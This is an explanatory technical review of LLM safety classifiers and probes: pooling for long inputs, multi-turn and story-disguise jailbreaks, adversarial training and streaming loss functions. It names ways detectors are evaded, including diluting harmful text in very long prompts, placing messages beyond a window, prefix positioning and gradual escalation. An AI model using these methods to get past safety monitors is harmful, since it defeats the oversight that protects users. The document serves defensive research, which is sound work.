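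Rewriting a request as a story could accidentally make it harmless. The researchers therefore counted an attack only if Gemini's answer to the story was at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. They first let the attacking model revise its story after each failure, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt. The final test makes only one attempt per request, so it tests an unfamiliar disguise rather than an adaptive attack.

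The researchers set each probe's threshold on validation data with no long inputs. For comparison, they prompted three Gemini models to judge the same requests.

### How a probe combines a million scores

A probe computes a score for every token but needs a single score for the whole input. The rule that turns many scores into one is called pooling. If the input has n tokens with scores v₁ to vₙ, mean pooling takes their average:

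z = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Suppose a harmful request contains 20 tokens that each score 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any input whose average score z is above 0. In a 200-token request the average is 0.1, so the probe flags it. If an attacker puts the same 20 tokens into a million-token prompt, the average falls to −0.9998 and the probe misses them. The harmful tokens score as high as before, but they make up 0.002% of the input instead of 10%.

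Attention pooling gives some tokens more weight than others. The probe learns to compute a second number, s, that measures how relevant each token is, and takes a weighted average:

z = (e^(s₁)·v₁ + … + e^(sₙ)·vₙ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

If s is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. The harmful passage then receives 94% of the total weight in the 200-token request, but only 0.3% in the million-token prompt, because a million small weights add up to far more than 20 large ones. Short inputs don't require a larger gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens, so a probe trained only on them has not had to learn one. Training on long inputs can widen the gap without changing the formula.

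Maximum pooling keeps only the highest score:

z = max(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

When a detector uses the maximum score across tokens, harmless text can't dilute the result, but a single misjudged token can trigger a false alarm. Longer inputs have more tokens to misjudge. If errors were independent and occurred on average once per million tokens, the detector would falsely flag 0.1% of 1,000-token texts and 63% of million-token prompts.

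A rolling window is a compromise. The probe calculates an average over every run of w neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

z = max over t of the average of vₜ₋w₊₁, …, vₜ

Kramár and colleagues average scores over windows of ten tokens, weighting the tokens in each window by attention. A single stray high score has less effect because it is averaged with its neighbours' lower scores, while a harmful passage of ten tokens or more still gets its full score wherever it appears.

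The table below applies the four rules to the example. In the last column, one harmless token mistakenly scores 8 and has the same attention weight as its neighbours.

| Pooling rule | Harmful passage in 200 tokens | Same passage in a million tokens | One stray token in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 9.4 | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Rolling window of ten | 10 | 10 | −0.1 |

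Only the rolling window gets all three cases right. It could still fail on other inputs, where a stray token with a high attention weight could dominate its window. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter rule for this problem that requires several windows to support a harmful verdict.

The study included two more designs. One is trained with mean pooling, but in use it keeps a running average that gives the newest token half the weight, and it takes the highest value the average reaches. The other came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and generated about 2,500 designs. The final one relies on the highest and lowest values across all tokens, so the search produced a form of maximum pooling by itself.

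### Long training data against new designs

The table below gives the published results for ten of the detectors, in per cent. The overall error is a weighted average of the error rates in all nine conditions, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. Applying the stated weights to the separate rates doesn't reproduce the published overall errors, so the last column is better for ranking the detectors than for calculation.

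| Detector | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn look-alikes flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Story attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7 | 6.06 | 19.67 | 13.51 | 20.65 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 13.42 | 13.11 | 20.85 | 33.87 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, long inputs in training | 1.17 | 1.34 | 4.92 | 29.34 | 35.50 | 2.38 |
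| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.72 | 4.76 | 6.56 | 32.05 | 27.61 | 2.53 |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 1.23 | 3.03 | 11.48 | 26.25 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe, short training only | 0.0 | 87.88 | 3.28 | 35.91 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.2 | 55.41 | 14.75 | 27.41 | 41.76 | 3.71 |
| Maximum-pooling probe | 7.76 | 0.4 | 3.28 | 30.50 | 44.78 | 5.35 |
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 0.5 | 99.13 | 8.20 | 63.32 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
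| Linear probe, running average | 13.55 | 1.73 | 75.41 | 5.41 | 14.15 | 8.63 |

The attention probe trained on short inputs missed 87.88% of the long attacks. Adding long inputs to its training data cut this to 1.34% and lowered its overall error from 3.53% to 2.38%. Changing the design instead lowered overall error nearly as much. Without training on long inputs, the rolling-window probe reached an overall error of 2.64% and the AlphaEvolve probe 2.53%.

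Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because activations take up so much memory. If a model represents each token with 5,000 numbers of two bytes each, one layer's activations take up 10 megabytes for a 1,000-token request and 10 gigabytes for a million-token prompt. The long examples did not all fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the researchers had to write software to load them in parts.

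A company that trains one final probe might accept the heavier training requirements, since a probe is so small. They are a bigger problem in research, where Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and AlphaEvolve tried thousands of designs. The new designs avoid these extra requirements but take time to invent, and a different kind of unfamiliar input might need another design.

The comparison between the two routes is close but imperfect. AlphaEvolve's search used feedback from long inputs to choose among designs, so long data shaped that probe even though its weights were never trained on any. The researchers also evaluated the long-trained probe separately and left it out of their significance tests. Among the new designs, those tests showed no reliable difference between the rolling-window probe and AlphaEvolve's.

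The study also gives inconsistent counts of the long attacks in its test. The miss rates of the short-trained probes all match whole numbers of misses out of 231, so the rolling-window probe's 3.03% would be just seven missed attacks. The gap between 88% and either solution is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the solutions could be.

Both routes also increased false alarms. The attention probe trained on short inputs flagged none of the long harmless inputs, though it hardly flagged any long harmful ones either. The false alarm rate was 1.17% after long-context training, 1.23% for the rolling window and 1.72% for AlphaEvolve. These rates are more than ten times the 0.1% that Anthropic allowed its experimental classifiers on real chats, so neither route produced a detector that could block long inputs by itself.

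The trade-off was most extreme with maximum pooling. The version in the table missed only one long attack in about 230 but flagged 7.76% of the long harmless inputs. A version with 20 scorers instead of ten missed no long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the harmless ones. The researchers set these thresholds on short inputs, where a maximum has far fewer chances to cause a false alarm. A higher threshold for long inputs might have prevented many of the false alarms, but the study used one threshold per detector.

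The new designs are useful because the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Kramár and colleagues also tried their probes on standard classification tasks, such as identifying a news story's topic, where the training and test examples came from the same source. On those tasks, the plain attention probe did as well as any other, including the rolling-window design.

### The same dilution in external classifiers

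A whole language model can also miss a harmful passage in a long text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55% of the long attacks, while the larger Flash missed 6%. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but in their results, Flash and Pro had lower overall error than every probe.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured the effect of input length on 15 open external classifiers, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately. They placed harmful and harmless passages in neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of harmful inputs caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless inputs correctly passed fell by only about one point.

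Long text causes this failure partly through its length but mostly by diluting the harmful part. Chen and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing inputs of the same lengths, filled either with Wikipedia text or with repeats of the harmful passage. Detection fell from 76% to 25% with the Wikipedia text, but only from 85% to 68% with the repeated passage.

The classifiers' attention patterns fit this explanation. Attention determines how much each earlier token in a language model affects the next one, and is a more elaborate form of the weighting in an attention probe. In the six classifiers the researchers examined, the share of attention on the harmful passage at the moment of decision fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the text grew. When they kept only the harmful passage, detection rose from 48% to 70%. When they instead kept the same amount of random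 Wikipedia text, detection fell to 24%, so a shorter input helped only if it contained the harmful part.

Detection rates fell much more for some classifiers than for others as inputs got longer. WildGuard caught 86% of harmful passages in the shortest inputs and 0.1% in the longest, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 84% to 69%. The two differ in base model, size and training data, so the results don't show which of these caused the gap.

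Chen and colleagues also found an architectural fix that needs no retraining. They split a long input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, ran the classifier on each piece, and flagged the whole input if the classifier flagged any piece. In tests on six classifiers, this raised the average F1 score on their main benchmark from 0.65 to 0.82. On a separate set of attacks hidden in long harmless text, it raised the share caught from 65% to 81%.

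The method is much like a rolling window with bigger windows and has similar drawbacks. Each extra piece is another chance for a false alarm, and F1 on a test full of harmful inputs is a poor guide to the false-positive rate on real traffic. Splitting also separates sentences that are harmful only in combination. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune any classifier on long examples, so their results don't show whether better data would have been as effective.

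### Harm spread across a conversation

Neither training on long inputs nor the new probe designs solved the multi-turn attacks in the Gemini study. The long-trained attention probe missed 29% of them, the rolling-window probe 26% and the AlphaEvolve probe 32%, even though the training set included multi-turn attacks. They missed 36%, 42% and 28%, respectively, of the attacks rewritten as stories, which were not in the training set.

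The linear probe with a running average missed only 5% of the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations, so it had mostly learned to treat long security conversations as attacks. Prompted Flash missed 14% of the attacks and flagged 20% of the harmless conversations.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and training on diverse data. That is plausible, but their experiments only partly test it. They did not report results for a new design trained on long inputs, so it's unknown whether combining the two would work better than either alone. They also did not vary the number of multi-turn attacks in training. The training data included only 41, about 1.3% of the examples they counted. The high miss rates show that this was not enough, but the effect of adding many more is unknown.

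Pooling may also be less useful here, because maximum pooling and rolling windows help when the harm is concentrated in one passage, and an attacker who escalates gradually may never write a passage that looks harmful alone. *Latent Undertow* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different problem, testing the Gemini study's pooling rules on text with typing errors. Pooling over many tokens kept the loss to half a percentage point or less when the errors disturbed a single place in the text, but even attention and maximum pooling lost about 3.8 points when the errors were spread throughout.

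A detector for gradual attacks has to relate one message to another. According to *Conf-Guard* (2026), a paper on multi-turn detection, most classifiers classify each turn alone and cannot use the history. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests the same detection method with and without that history. When the detector was given all the user's messages so far instead of only the latest one, the share of harmful conversations it missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%, and the false-positive rate fell from 51% to 22%. These percentages would fit a test with as few as 41 harmless conversations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even the lower false-positive rate is far too high for use.

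The clearest multi-turn evidence on detector design comes from the security company Zscaler. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. The attacks included gradual escalation, repeated rephrasing after a refusal, and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking questions. The harmless half included conversations with the same structure as attacks, such as questions that become steadily more complex.

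Their detector works in two stages. A small language model first converts each message into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network then uses attention to compare the summaries, and can also draw on individual words in any message. To measure what the second stage adds, the researchers replaced it with a plain average of the summaries and trained both versions on the same data.

The version that averaged caught 75.6% of the attacks and flagged 4.62% of the harmless conversations. The full detector caught 92.1% and flagged 2.82%. Most of the improvement in detection came from comparing the messages, because the detector still caught 90.8% of the attacks without access to individual words, although it then flagged 5.08% of the harmless conversations.

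Here the detector's design made a large difference that the data alone did not. The averaging version had trained on about 48,000 attack conversations, over a thousand times as many as the Gemini probes had, and still missed a quarter of the attacks. The two studies' miss rates aren't directly comparable because their tests were so different. Training also mattered, since Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger model that was prompted but not trained for the task, caught 78.3% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.8%.

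Zscaler built this benchmark itself, partly from synthetic conversations of the same types as those in the training set, which favours its own detector. The attacks were also fixed in advance. The detector reads only the latest 24 messages, so an attacker who knew this could put an important message early and fill the rest of the conversation with harmless talk.

Training on conversations takes more work than collecting them. If a classifier has to recognise an attack at any stage, its training set needs the first turn, the first two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. A ten-turn conversation therefore becomes 55 turns of text. If a dataset contains only the attacker's messages, the developer also has to generate the model's replies.

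To avoid processing full conversations, Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, reduced each one to a list of the user's messages for both training and use. For a set of 779 conversations, this cut the training text from 15.7 million tokens to 169,000, a factor of 93. How this affected detection depended heavily on the classifier. Kim fine-tuned three external classifiers on full conversations and on three list formats, with three random seeds each, and measured the share of multi-turn attacks they caught.

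| Classifier | Full conversations | Bulleted list | Numbered list | List written as computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Only Qwen3Guard improved, and only with bullets. Changing the bullets to numbers lowered its result by 60 points, although the messages were the same. Nemotron's result with bullets had a standard deviation of 23.8 points across the three seeds. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that flagged more of everything would look better. A developer who wanted the savings would need to test each format on their own classifier, using several seeds and including harmless conversations.

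## Adversarial examples in training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the classifier, trains it on the resulting examples, and then attacks the new version. Augmentation, by contrast, adds examples altered with known disguises, without checking which of them fool the classifier. The architecture stays the same in adversarial training, so any gain in robustness comes from training. The gains are often large against the kind of attack used in training. They are less predictable against other kinds, and there is little evidence that they last against attackers who adapt.

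### The training loop

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained text classifiers with a simple version of the loop:

1. Train the classifier on ordinary labelled examples.
2. Take some of the training examples and alter them to make the current classifier get them wrong.
3. Add the altered examples to a pool, with their original labels.
4. Train the classifier on a mixture of clean examples and examples from the pool.
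5. Go back to step 2 with the new classifier.

In each round, they attacked 200 examples and trained on 1,000. By round r the pool held 200r attacked examples, and the number they drew from it was:

min(800, 200r)

The rest of each round's 1,000 examples came from a fixed set of 20,000 clean ones. The first round used 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones, and every round from the fourth onwards used 800 attacked and 200 clean. The clean examples help the classifier stay accurate on ordinary text, and in these experiments that accuracy usually held steady or improved.

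Some developers add only successful attacks to the pool. Howe and colleagues added all 200 attacks, successful or not. Once the pool was too large for the training mixture to include all of it, they sampled recent and high-loss examples more often. They also strengthened the attack during training, from 8 search steps per example to 64, because the classifier soon became so robust to an attack of fixed strength that the attack hardly ever succeeded.

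Ordinary training looks for the weights w that give the lowest average loss L over examples x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after the worst alteration a from a permitted set A:

minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ max over a in A of L(w, a(x), y) ]

Step 2 is an approximate search for that maximum. If the search is weak, it misses the worst alterations, and the classifier never trains on them. Also, if A includes only text added at the end of a prompt, the loss doesn't measure how the classifier handles text added at the start.

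### Three sources of attacks

Optimised text comes from a program that repeatedly changes a few tokens to push the classifier towards a wrong answer, and it usually looks like gibberish. Howe and colleagues used three such attacks, all of which add a short string to the prompt. The weakest tries random tokens. The strongest uses the classifier's gradients, which indicate how each change would affect its output, so it needs the classifier's weights. The third is a search that works without the weights. A developer has the weights of its own classifier, so it can train against stronger attacks than most outsiders could run.

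Optimised text has reliable labels, because a string of gibberish seldom changes what the rest of the prompt means. In two of Howe and colleagues' tasks, the added text could not change the correct answer, and they checked samples from the other tasks by hand.

Gibberish can be hard to filter out by measuring how unpredictable each passage is. In a small test on 21 prompts, the search attack raised the peak unpredictability of only two, because the others already contained passages at least as unpredictable as the added text.

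A language model can also write attacks, such as role-play or conversations that escalate gradually. These look more like what people send, and a developer can generate them in large numbers. As with paraphrasing, though, disguising a harmful request may make it harmless, and its label would then be wrong.

Attacks from human testers show what determined people try, but are expensive to collect. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 in their bug-bounty programme. Human attacks are also hard to label. When the researchers gave a random sample of the testers' prompts to a model with no refusal training, only about 16% produced an answer that counted as harmful. The researchers suspect that testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Labelling every such prompt "harmful" would probably add many wrong labels to the training set.

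### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues studied the effect of size by turning two families of open language models into classifiers. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The Pythia models are useful for this comparison because their developers trained every size on the same text.

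The six tasks were recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, choosing the more helpful of two AI conversations, choosing the more harmless of two AI conversations, checking whether two passwords matched, and finding the longer of two words. Only the harmlessness task resembles the work of a safety classifier. It was one of the two hardest, and no classifier reached 75% accuracy on it even without an attack. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had been right about the example beforehand, so these ordinary mistakes did not inflate the attack success rate.

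Before adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

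Adversarial training helped classifiers of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Those rounds used only 1,000 attacked examples, compared with the 20,000 clean ones the classifiers had already trained on. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for all sizes.

Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round required more. Classifiers of all sizes improved at a similar pace, so a large classifier that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

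In this study, adversarial training improved robustness more reliably than increasing model size did. On spam, classifiers with more than 50 times as many parameters were no more robust, while adversarial training helped both small and large classifiers. But size is only one part of architecture, and these experiments did not compare different ways of reading a prompt or combining token scores.

### Transfer to unfamiliar attacks

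Developers rarely know which attacks a classifier will face, so Howe and colleagues tested their trained classifiers on attacks that differed from the training attack in strength, method or position.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, up to 64 steps | Same attack, 128 steps | Robustness carried over at every size |
| Gradient attack | Weaker search attack | Robustness carried over at every size |
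| Random tokens | Gradient attack | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small classifiers; large ones gained less |
| Gradient attack, text at the end | Same attack, text 90% of the way through | Large classifiers kept most of their robustness; small ones improved more slowly or levelled off |
| Gradient attack, text at the end | Same attack, text at the start | No size was reliably robust |

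Training on a strong attack protected classifiers against a weaker one, but training on the weaker attack gave much less protection against the strong one. The researchers suspect that small classifiers learn a simple rule from random tokens, such as treating an unexpected ending as a warning sign. Large classifiers were already harder to fool, so this rule helped them less.

Moving the added text to the start of the prompt, in an otherwise identical attack, undid much of the benefit. We would expect this from the formula, since the permitted set A had included only text at the end. This test provides weaker evidence than the others because the attack took so much computation that the researchers used only one random seed. A developer could include several positions in training, but the attack would then have more possibilities to search, and each round would take more computation.

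Increasing classifier size helped more in these tests than it had without adversarial training. Large classifiers handled small changes to the text better, so a larger architecture seems to let a classifier learn more from the same adversarial examples.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from compute

Attackers can also spend more. Howe and colleagues compared the computation a defender puts into adversarial training with the computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of fooling the classifier on a single input. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship for each classifier is roughly a line with slope s. If the defender multiplies its computation by m, the attacker has to multiply its own by:

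m^s

The slope was below 1 at every size studied. If it were 0.5, for example, and the defender doubled its computation, the attacker would need only 41% more. The attacker therefore gains an advantage when both sides double their computation. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the test attack differed from the training attack.

A slope only compares rates of growth, though. The defender pays for training once, while the attacker pays for every input. Even if a defender with a large budget gets less from each additional doubling, it could still make each attack too expensive for most people.

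Larger models also took more compute to attack for the same amount of compute used in defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large classifier would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation, and they also point out that finding adversarial examples with less compute, by altering a model's internal activations instead of its text, might shift the trend in the defender's favour.

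Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the public data from these experiments and registered the method before looking at any results. The reanalysis covers eight Pythia classifiers, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It measures the computation B that adversarial training needs to bring the attack success rate down to 10% and hold it there at the next check, without costing more than two points of accuracy on clean text. Canale then fits this relationship with the number of parameters N:

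B = a · N^α

If α were 1, the cost of adversarial training would grow in proportion to the size of the classifier. The estimates were all lower.

| Task | Estimate of α | 95% interval | Cost for a classifier ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

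On spam, reaching the target took about 0.3% of the computation used in the model's original training at the smallest size, and about 0.03% at the largest. Howe and colleagues had already found that larger models need more computation in absolute terms to become robust, but in the reanalysis this amount grew more slowly than model size. The computation needed for an attack with a fixed number of steps grows roughly in proportion to model size, so it should rise faster than the defender's as models grow. This supports the suggestion that increasing model size favours the defender in the long run, but the attacker still has the advantage at any fixed size.

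The estimates may be too low. The original study trained small models for more rounds, with a slower increase in attack strength, which probably inflated the compute used to defend them and made it seem to grow more slowly with model size. Only the four smallest models had the same training schedule, and for them α on spam was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the estimates are too low. The reanalysis also omits the harmlessness task and uses the same kind of attack in training and testing.

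The choice of training attack mattered more than any of these estimates. Canale found that classifiers trained on random tokens missed the 10% target at every size, with the gradient attack succeeding at least 15% of the time. More rounds of training on a weak attack therefore did not make up for its weakness.

### Automated red teaming for Anthropic's classifiers

A safety classifier has to handle fluent attacks as well as the optimised gibberish that is convenient for experiments. Sharma and colleagues used automated red teaming to produce fluent attacks. They gave a helpful-only language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a set of forbidden questions, and asked it to write new attacks, including long conversations. They prompted other models to check whether the target system had refused and whether its answer was harmful. Successful attacks went into a pool, and the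 attacking model received some of them as examples for its next attempts.

Adding every successful attack to the training data made the classifiers do worse on automated tests and flag too many harmless prompts. The cause was the many attacks that had produced something harmful without getting an answer to the original question. The researchers therefore filtered the attacks by comparing answers, much as they did for the attacks in their tests.

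They also added a nearly equal number of harmless conversations about the same dangerous subjects, such as questions about whether international law bans chemical weapons. Without these, all the new examples would have been harmful. The attacks and harmless conversations together usually made up less than 2% of the training set. The researchers added them in one-off batches, a looser process than the round-by-round training of Howe and colleagues.

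Sharma and colleagues report that the data improved their classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They left it out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because its labels were unreliable, and those classifiers still did well against unfamiliar disguises. Written rules and ordinary augmentation can therefore also make classifiers robust to disguises missing from the training data.

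The researchers had less success training a language model to refuse the attacks itself. In preliminary experiments, training on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

### ExpGuard+ and the detection of disguises

Adding a small number of attacks to the training data can help if the original set lacks them. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an external classifier with 7 billion parameters to recognise harmful requests in finance, medicine and law, where technical language can hide the harm. It did only marginally better than WildGuard, an earlier general-purpose classifier, against disguised requests in these fields. They then added 270 disguised requests from the same fields to a training set of 56,653 examples and retrained the classifier. The new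 version, ExpGuard+, clearly outperformed every other classifier in the comparison, although the added requests made up less than 0.5% of its training data.

Whether this counts as transfer depends on how similar the test attacks were to the new training examples. Choi and colleagues tested four attack methods. One, in which a language model writes the disguise, had also produced the 270 training prompts. The other three encoded the request, reordered its text or added generated text to it. ExpGuard+ therefore did well on three types of attack that were missing from the added prompts. The subject matter was less challenging, because the specialised test requests came from the same three fields and largely the same process as the training data. The attacks also targeted a small chat model, so nobody had adapted them to ExpGuard+'s weaknesses.

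The test also counts only how many harmful requests each classifier catches. Some of the older classifiers caught more of the specialised requests after the attack disguised them. Choi and colleagues suspect that these classifiers failed to understand the technical language but recognised the unusual form of the disguise. Training on 270 disguised harmful requests could have taught ExpGuard+ the same shortcut. Testing it on harmless requests in the same disguises would show how much of its improvement came from recognising harm.

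The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini also did well against some jailbreaks they had not been trained on. The table gives the share of short requests for help with cyberattacks that each detector missed, with and without known jailbreaks.

| Detector | Undisguised attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, short training only | 9.98% | 2.40% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.58% | 2.41% |
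| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.74% | 11.28% |
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 13.69% | 70.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 8.74% |

The attention probe missed fewer requests with jailbreaks than without them, so the jailbreaks seem to have made the attacks easier to spot. Architecture made a very large difference on requests with jailbreaks. The linear probe had the same training data as the attention probe but missed 70% of them. An earlier version of the AlphaEvolve probe missed 42%, although it did about as well as the final version on requests without jailbreaks.

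Recognising an attack's disguise can help a classifier when ordinary users have little reason to write that way, but it helps much less when the disguise is ordinary prose. One attention probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks but 43% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these tests used either fixed attacks or an automatic search with a limited budget. A person can learn from each failure and switch to another type of attack. The prototype in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme had been trained on automated red teaming, but human testers still got some detailed answers from it.

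Kramár and colleagues write that their new probe designs, cascades and selection of good random seeds do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. This was not a direct test of adversarial training, but they cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues arguing that stopping such attacks is extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

The experiments of Howe and colleagues point the same way even for attackers who never change their method. The success rate ρ rose smoothly with the attacker's computation κ, both before and after adversarial training. The relationship was approximately:

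ρ / (1 − ρ) = c · κ^a

The constants c and a depend on the classifier and the attack. Adversarial training lowers the attack's success rate for a given amount of computation. In spam detection, an attack that used a millionth of the computation of the model's original training succeeded about half the time before adversarial training, and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it. But a low success rate applies only to the amount of computation used in the test. If a were 1, an attack that succeeded 2% of the time would succeed 17% of the time with ten times the computation, and 67% with a hundred times.

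## The loss function: teaching a classifier when to raise an alarm

A developer can also change the loss function, which determines how much each mistake counts, without changing the training examples. The loss function matters most for streaming classifiers, which score an answer after every token so that the system can stop it midway. Each training label usually covers a whole conversation, so the developer has to decide how to apply one label to hundreds or thousands of scores.

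### One label for many tokens

Suppose two training conversations open with the same harmless questions about laboratory equipment. In one, the user goes on to ask for help with a weapon, so the label is 1. The other stays harmless, so the label is 0. The simplest streaming loss applies each conversation's label to all of its tokens. During the shared opening, the classifier has seen identical text and must give both conversations the same score p. Together they add this much to the loss at each token:

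−log(p) − log(1 − p)

This sum is lowest at p = 0.5, so the classifier learns to give a harmless opening a score of 0.5. More generally, if a share h of the training conversations with some opening turn harmful, the loss is lowest at p = h, so the score becomes an estimate of the probability that a conversation with that opening will turn harmful.

Forecasting harm can be useful because it lets the system stop an answer before the harmful part. But harmful conversations are far more common in training sets than in real traffic, so the forecasts greatly overestimate the risk of harm. The developer has to raise the threshold above the scores of harmless openings, and the classifier then misses harmful passages that score no higher than those openings.

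One solution is to label every token. *NExT-Guard* (2026) lists three streaming detectors trained this way: SCM, Kelp and Qwen3Guard-Stream. Someone then has to mark where the harm begins, which takes more work, and the starting point can be a matter of opinion when a conversation escalates slowly. As a compromise, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) labels each chunk of a conversation separately. If only the last of ten chunks is harmful, the other nine count as harmless, and the uncertainty about where the harm begins is limited to the last chunk. Anthropic trains its classifiers on whole-conversation labels, which its synthetic-data pipeline supplies without extra work.

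### The loss for Anthropic's 2025 output classifier

Sharma and colleagues built their output classifier by fine-tuning a language model with a "value head", an added layer that turns the activations at each token into a single raw score z. For an answer of T tokens with label y, the loss is:

L = λ · L_LM + [ BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T) ]

BCE is binary cross-entropy, and p_t is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, that the complete answer is harmful. L_LM is the standard loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. The L_LM term is a form of regularisation, which discourages the classifier from fitting quirks of the training examples. To keep this term low, the classifier has to remain a competent language model while it learns to detect harm. Training a probe doesn't require the term, because it leaves the monitored model unchanged.

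Both the input and the output classifier did better when the researchers trained them to produce the verdict as the next word than when they used a value head. The researchers suspect that the next-word format makes better use of what the model already knows, overfits less because it adds no new weights, and lets the prompt describe the task. The input classifier benefited more and uses this format. The output classifier uses a value head despite the lower performance, because a value head makes streaming simpler.

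The researchers considered two ways to compute p_t. The direct way converts only the current token's raw score into a probability, written σ(z_t). The other takes the highest value so far:

m_t = max( σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(z_t) )

This running maximum matches how the deployed system works. Once a single token's score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer, and a later low score cannot restart it.

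For example, an answer might have three tokens with raw scores of −3, 3 and −2. If the answer is harmful, the direct method adds 2.13 to the loss for the last token, even though the system would already have stopped. The running maximum adds only 0.05 for that token. If the answer is harmless, the running maximum adds 3.05 for the false alarm at the second token and again at the third. In a longer answer it would do so at every later token, so an early false alarm would add a lot to the loss.

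The running maximum also makes training less stable, because each loss term corrects only the highest-scoring token and gives no signal to the others. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the direct method and change over gradually:

p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · m_t

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Halfway through training, ω is two-thirds, so the last token in the example has a p_t of 0.67, between its direct value of 0.12 and the running maximum of 0.95. The researchers found that the running maximum improved performance and that raising ω gradually kept training stable, but they published no figures for either effect.

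The running maximum does not solve the problem of the harmless opening. If the scores only rise, as in −3, −2, 3, the running maximum equals the current score at every token. The loss is then the same as with the direct method, and the harmless opening of a harmful answer still counts as harmful.

A streaming classifier can also raise the right alarm too late. To test for this, the researchers took 10,000 answers produced by jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. For each answer blocked by the output classifier, they used a language model to judge the text a user would have seen up to the token that triggered the alarm. That text was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

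### Smoothed scores and weighted losses

Cunningham and colleagues designed a different loss for the linear probes in Anthropic's 2026 system. The formulas here follow the January 2026 version of their paper. The first change is to smooth the raw scores by averaging each one with the 15 before it:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one stray token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −1, the average is −0.44, so the stray token has little effect. A harmful passage of 16 tokens that each score 3 still averages 3. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If the scores jump from −3 to 3 where the harm begins, the average does not rise above zero until the ninth harmful token. The loss skips the first 15 tokens because they come before the first full 16-token window. A conversation shorter than 16 tokens gets a single prediction from the average of all its scores.

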